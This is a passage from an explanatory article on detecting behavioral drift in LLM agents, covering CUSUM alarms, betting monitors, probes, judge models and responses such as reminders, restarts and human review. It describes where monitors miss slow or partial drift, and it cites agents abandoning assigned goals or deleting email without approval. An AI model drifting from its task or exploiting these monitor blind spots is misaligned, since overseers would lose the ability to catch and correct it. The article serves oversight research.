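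Rule violations are the easiest signal to interpret. A program can check whether an agent deleted an email without approval, but it cannot easily check whether the agent has changed its goal. Test questions and judges cover more kinds of drift but are less reliable. For example, GPT-5's opinions did not match its actions, and Ding and colleagues' five judges disagreed with one another.

Probes that read a model's activations are promising because they take little compute to run. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports that probes recognized harmful prompts better than several larger models acting as judges. But classifying one prompt is easier than following a session, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes struggle with long contexts and multi-turn conversations, where drift occurs.

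A signal that separates good runs from bad ones may still work poorly as an alarm. The usual measure of separation is AUC, the probability that a monitor ranks a random bad case above a random good one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites work in which a critic with an AUC of 0.94 could lower an agent's success rate once the critic was allowed to intervene.

### CUSUM: adding up evidence of a change

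Suppose a healthy agent breaks some minor rule on 2% of its steps. An alarm at every violation would go off every 50 steps on average, even if nothing had changed. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", combines evidence from several steps instead. At each step it adds the log likelihood ratio of "the agent has changed" to "the agent is normal", and it never lets the total fall below zero:

new sum = max(0, old sum + log likelihood ratio)

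The alarm goes off when the sum reaches a set level. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* that the ratio is negative on average before a change and positive afterward. The sum therefore stays near zero while the agent is normal and climbs after the agent changes.

If the operator wants to detect a rise in violations from 2% to 20% of steps, each violation adds ln(0.20/0.02) = 2.30 and each clean step adds ln(0.80/0.98) = −0.20.

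| Step | Violation? | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.30 |
| 3 | No | 2.10 |
| 4 | No | 1.90 |
| 5 | Yes | 4.20 |
| 6 | No | 4.00 |
| 7 | Yes | 6.30 |

With an alarm level of 4.6, the alarm sounds at step 7. At a violation rate of 20%, the sum rises by about 0.298 per step on average, so the typical delay is roughly the alarm level divided by 0.298. The average time to a false alarm is at least e raised to the power of the alarm level (*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm*, 2019).

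| Alarm level | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm | Delay if 20% of steps become violations | Delay if every step becomes a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6 | About 100 steps | About 15 steps | 2 steps |
| 9.2 | About 9,900 steps | About 31 steps | 4 steps |

Doubling the alarm level doubles the delay but squares the guaranteed minimum for the average number of steps between false alarms, so the extra protection adds fairly little delay. The actual average can be well above that minimum. In this example, if violations are independent, the lower level gives more than 1,000 steps between false alarms on average, because reaching 4.6 takes two violations in a row or three close together.

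The floor at zero prevents a long clean record from delaying the alarm. Without it, the sum would average about −153 after 1,000 normal steps and would take about 500 steps at the higher violation rate to return to zero. The learner that assumed fixed coins had the same problem. Adams and MacKay's change-point algorithm avoids this delay by tracking a probability for every run length, whereas CUSUM stores only one number.

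### Partial and slow changes

A complete switch is easy to detect, even with a cautious alarm, but smaller changes are much harder. With the weights above, the sum rises on average only if more than about 8% of steps are violations. If an agent's violation rate went from 2% to 5%, it would be breaking the rule two and a half times as often, yet the sum would still tend to fall.

The operator could choose weights for a smaller change, such as a rise from 2% to 4%. A violation would then add 0.69 and a clean step would subtract 0.02. The average gain after the change would be only 0.008 per step, so reaching even the lower alarm level would take several hundred steps. A rate that rises slowly causes the same difficulty, because it spends a long time in the range where each step provides little evidence.

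Even a delay of two steps is too long when one violation does irreversible harm. An agent that deletes an inbox in bulk may finish before any running sum reaches its alarm level. For actions like these, the software should check each action against the rule before it runs and block any violation.

### What a false-alarm guarantee covers

A false alarm can come well before step 9,900 even if false alarms average 9,900 steps apart. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* describes how the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, in which early alarms are common. If the true average were 9,900, about 10% of healthy 1,000-step sessions would set off an alarm. An operator running 1,000 agents for 100 steps each per day would get about ten false alarms daily.

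The guarantee also assumes that steps are independent, but in a conversation they are not. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* for treating a session as a dependent process because each prompt may respond to earlier outputs.

Suppose a healthy agent still breaks the rule on 2% of steps, but in runs of five because it retries a forbidden command. A run then starts about once every 250 steps. Four violations in a row are enough to reach the alarm threshold of 9.2, so false alarms come about every 250 steps instead of the guaranteed 9,900.

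Xie suggests looking for a change in how each observation depends on the past. In this example, four out of five violations are normally followed by another, so the second violation in a run should add very little to the sum. The operator has to learn such patterns from healthy sessions.

CUSUM also requires the operator to say in advance what normal and changed behavior look like. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, relax this requirement. Their monitor works like a gambler who bets that the data have changed:

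1. **Choose a bet.** Using only past observations, the monitor picks a feature that it expects to be more common after the change, such as reviews that mention a restaurant's atmosphere.
2. **Score it.** The return, r, is the feature's value in the new observation minus its average in a calibration set of normal examples.
3. **Update the wealth.** The new wealth is (1 + old wealth) × (1 + λr), where λ sets the size of the bet.
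4. **Raise an alarm.** The alarm goes off when the wealth reaches a set level, such as 100.

If nothing has changed, the bets gain nothing on average, and the wealth grows only by the one unit added at each step. Reaching 100 therefore takes at least 100 steps on average, whatever the betting strategy. With a finite calibration set this holds only approximately, but 30 examples were enough in the experiments. On restaurant reviews, bird photographs and clinical notes drafted by AI, monitors that learned what to bet on detected changes faster than monitors with a fixed measure. When a language model proposed the features, the alarm also included a readable description of what might have changed.

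The proof still assumes independent observations, so the guarantee does not cover successive turns of one conversation. The method is better suited to comparing separate sessions, for example to check whether an update has changed an agent's behavior.

For a single session, a practical alternative is to set the alarm level using whole healthy sessions. The operator records the highest sum each one reaches and picks a level that only 5% of them exceed. This allows for dependence between steps, provided the sessions are independent of one another and resemble those being monitored. Even if none of the healthy sessions sets off an alarm, the operator needs 59 of them to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.

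### Tests on conversations

CUSUM has done poorly in conversations that change only partially. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave three models 100-turn tasks such as tracking a budget or a warehouse's stock. With the full history in the context, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder. The decline began so early that a detector had no normal period to use as a baseline.

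To test detectors fairly, Şenol kept accuracy stable by replacing the history with a correct summary of the current state, then made the questions harder at set turns. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini detected the change within 33 turns in 6 of 18 such dialogues with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B.

The rule's design explains some of these misses. It tracked the average of the last 20 answers and ignored the first 20 averages, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes came at turn 34. A later version that used individual answers caught 14 and 15 of the 18. But it raised an alarm in 3 of the 12 unchanged Llama dialogues, and Şenol designed it after seeing the first results.

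In simulations, a single dialogue was enough for reliable detection only when accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage points, but the scheduled changes lowered it by 10 to 30. Pooling six dialogues lowered the detectable drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 lowered it to 10. Pooling worked because all the dialogues changed at the same turn. It would help detect a faulty update that affects every session, but it would dilute the signal from a switch that occurs in only one.

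Both versions of the rule also required the right answers, which an operator usually doesn't have. Signals that don't require the answers worked less well. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% with the full history, the similarity between its repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The agreement between its repeated answers fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but only gradually and well after accuracy had collapsed. A persona or goal switch could be just as hard to notice, since a model that has fully adopted a new goal may pursue it consistently. A monitor therefore has to compare behavior with the assigned task or persona, not just check whether it is consistent.

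### Tests on agents

*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) had more success with abrupt changes. Its monitor needs no examples of failure, because it uses a small network trained on healthy runs to predict the next step's text, token probabilities and action details. It then feeds the prediction errors into CUSUM, keeping a separate sum for each kind of signal and using the highest, so that the other signals don't mask a change in one.

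Dubey tested the monitor on 2,823 agent runs, mostly with small open models. In four of five data sets, it caught 66% to 86% of the abrupt goal changes Dubey had inserted. No monitor that scored one step at a time detected slow goal drift.

The monitor also needed time after the change to detect it. On an outside collection of agent runs, it caught only about 5% of failures with its threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate. Most of those runs ended within three steps of the failure. When at least nine steps remained after the failure, it caught 51%.

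Dubey also could not transfer a calibrated monitor from one model to another. A monitor calibrated on a Qwen model raised an alarm in 75% of healthy runs by a Llama model, and it ranked failures no better than chance. After it was recalibrated on Llama's healthy runs, it reached an AUC of 0.885. An operator who replaces an agent's model should therefore expect to recalibrate the monitor.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, missed different kinds of failure than Dubey's monitor did. It caught 55% of failures overall, with false alarms in 5% of healthy cases. It caught all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18% of the cases with corrupted agent data, while Dubey's monitor caught all of the corrupted cases in the same data set. Dubey's monitor takes little compute, so it could run at every step while the judge checks less often for goal drift.

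He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, argue that a monitor must assess the whole run so far, because each step a drifting agent takes may be reasonable by itself. They tried nine measures of single steps, such as how predictable a command was, and the best had an AUC of 73%. When they scored complete runs on whether the agent had kept to its role, its goal and the available evidence, the AUC was 97% to 99%.

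The comparison exaggerates the difference. He and colleagues labeled every step of a drifting run as drifted, including the normal steps before the drift began. If half of the steps in those runs were normal, even a perfect detector of drifted steps would have an AUC of only 75%.

Their online monitor is better evidence for the approach. At each step, a language model compares the latest action with the task, and a fixed formula adds any deviation to a running total that gradually gives older deviations less weight. With GPT-4o or Qwen3.5-9B making the comparison, the monitor scored above 93% on F1, which combines the share of drifting runs it caught with the share of its alarms that were correct. It raised no alarm in at least 95.8% of healthy runs.

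These runs averaged about eight steps, and the researchers had constructed the drift. False alarms would be a bigger problem in long sessions. If 4% of healthy eight-step stretches set off an alarm, a healthy 800-step session would almost certainly set off at least one. The monitor also performed poorly when an agent left work unfinished, or carried on after finishing, while every step still looked plausible. Its median F1 in these cases was 18%, though it did much better on desktop tasks, where it could detect that the task was complete.

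### Choosing a response

After an alarm, an operator can remind the model of its instructions, restart it from a clean context, remove the material that caused the drift, or pause the agent for human review. Which response should help depends on which explanation of drift is correct.

| Response | Accumulated evidence | Inferred change of situation | Copying and feedback | Fading instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
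| Reminder | Works if it outweighs the evidence so far | A short one works, but a few contrary messages undo it | Helps little while drifted replies remain | Works at once, then fades |
| Restart from a clean context | Works | Works | Works | Works |
| Removing contrary material | Works if little similar material remains | Works if it removes the signs of a change | Works if it removes the model's drifted replies | Does little |
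| Where a reviewer should look | Anywhere in the history | Just before the switch | The first slip | The distance to the instructions, or their absence |

If evidence accumulates, detecting a switch late also makes it harder to reverse. In the earlier example with log-odds of −6 + 0.75√N, the switch came after 64 examples. Suppose each step adds one example and a reminder lowers the log-odds by 1. After a delay of 15 steps, the log-odds are 0.67, and the reminder lowers them to −0.33. After 31 steps, they are 1.31, and the reminder lowers them only to 0.31, which is still above zero. Even with the earlier reminder, the log-odds return to zero after about eight more examples.

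The effects of real reminders have lasted for different lengths of time. Ding and colleagues used a short exchange whose effect lasted about 100 messages, while the effect of Dongre and colleagues' reminders sometimes wore off.

A restart should work under every explanation of the switch, so it is a sensible choice when the cause is unknown. But if the same kind of messages keep arriving, the model will drift again after about as many as it took the first time. A restart also discards the agent's progress, and anything the operator carries over may bring the drift back. Compaction is not a substitute, because it leaves a summary of the old session and can drop the rules.

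Şenol's results suggest keeping the facts of a task outside the transcript. Sending each new question with a summary of the current state, instead of the full history, raised accuracy by 52 to 59 percentage points. A separate program wrote those summaries, so they were always correct. An agent's own notes would probably help less.

An operator can also roll a session back partway. Dubey returned failed runs to the last step at which the agent had gathered facts and had it continue from there. Of 55 runs with wrong answers, retrying this way fixed 16%, and adding a message that named the check the agent had failed fixed 45%. Most of these failures were errors such as wrong totals, so the results are only indirect evidence about drift. In a much smaller test, retrying fixed four of five runs with inserted goal drift.

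### Removing the right material

Removal keeps more of the agent's work than a restart does, but the operator has to know what to remove. *DriftGuard* (2026) addresses this problem for agents that retrieve saved memories. An operator could test each memory directly by neutralizing it and replaying the later steps to see whether the agent's behavior changes, but this takes too long during a live session. *DriftGuard* therefore runs such replays beforehand and uses them to train a model that estimates each memory's risk before the agent acts. Judging memories by how relevant or surprising they looked was not enough to identify the harmful ones.

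Deleting the most obvious passage may also achieve little, as Geng and colleagues found with political texts.

The model's own replies are easier to find. In a separate experiment, Şenol took 48 math problems that other researchers had split into pieces and gave models one piece per turn. One version of the context contained the user's messages and the model's earlier replies, and the other contained only the user's messages.

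| Model | Correct with its own replies | Correct without them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 90% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 85% | 96% |
| Mistral-7B | 6% | 35% |

The difference for Llama-4 Scout could be due to chance. The other differences are consistent with a model's outputs feeding back into its behavior, though removing the replies also shortened the context. Removing them is an easy fix for an operator to try when the user's messages contain everything the model needs.

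Human review is the least tested of the four responses. Xie lists it among the possible actions after an alarm, along with audits and suspending a feature, but gives no data on how well it works. The agent should stop while it waits for the reviewer. Otherwise it will keep filling its context with contrary evidence or with replies it can copy.

### When to send a correction, and what it should say

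Monitoring could save effort by triggering reminders only when a model has drifted. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* tested this in its 1,200 conversations with simulated students. Some students received corrective prompts at three fixed points. Others received one whenever their symptom rating had moved about 4.3 points from its starting level, with up to five opportunities.

The researchers found no overall advantage for triggered prompts over scheduled ones. Drift was so common that the typical conversation received five short reminders or four repetitions of the full persona when prompts were triggered, compared with three on the fixed schedule. This kind of trigger also works only after drift has occurred, whereas scheduled prompts can come before it.

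Triggered prompts did better than fixed-schedule prompts at two of the seven ratings, the fourth and the sixth. These were the ratings at which the fixed-schedule group had not just received a prompt, so the difference may reflect how recent the last prompt was. In the fixed-schedule groups, the average score hardly changed across intervals with a new prompt but fell by about five points across intervals without one, although the intervals without one included the drop at the start of the conversation.

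The content of the prompt mattered more than its timing. In the most successful condition, a separate model compared the student's recent behavior with its behavior at the start and wrote two to four sentences about what to correct.

| Prompt | Average score at the start | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 |
| Short reminder, triggered | 26.6 | 10.6 |
| Full persona, triggered | 26.2 | 12.9 |
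| Specific correction, triggered | 26.6 | 18.9 |

The specific corrections preserved far more of the persona and typically used three prompts in total per conversation. Monitoring therefore seems more useful for deciding what to correct than when. Specific corrections on a fixed schedule might work just as well, but the experiment did not include them.

The relapse between prompts also doesn't identify the cause of the drift. The software deleted each prompt after one reply, so the prompt's effect should weaken under any explanation. Ding and colleagues' reminder stayed in the context and its effect lasted far longer, but the task and models were also different. Testing temporary and permanent versions of the same correction would show how much of that difference comes from leaving the correction in place.
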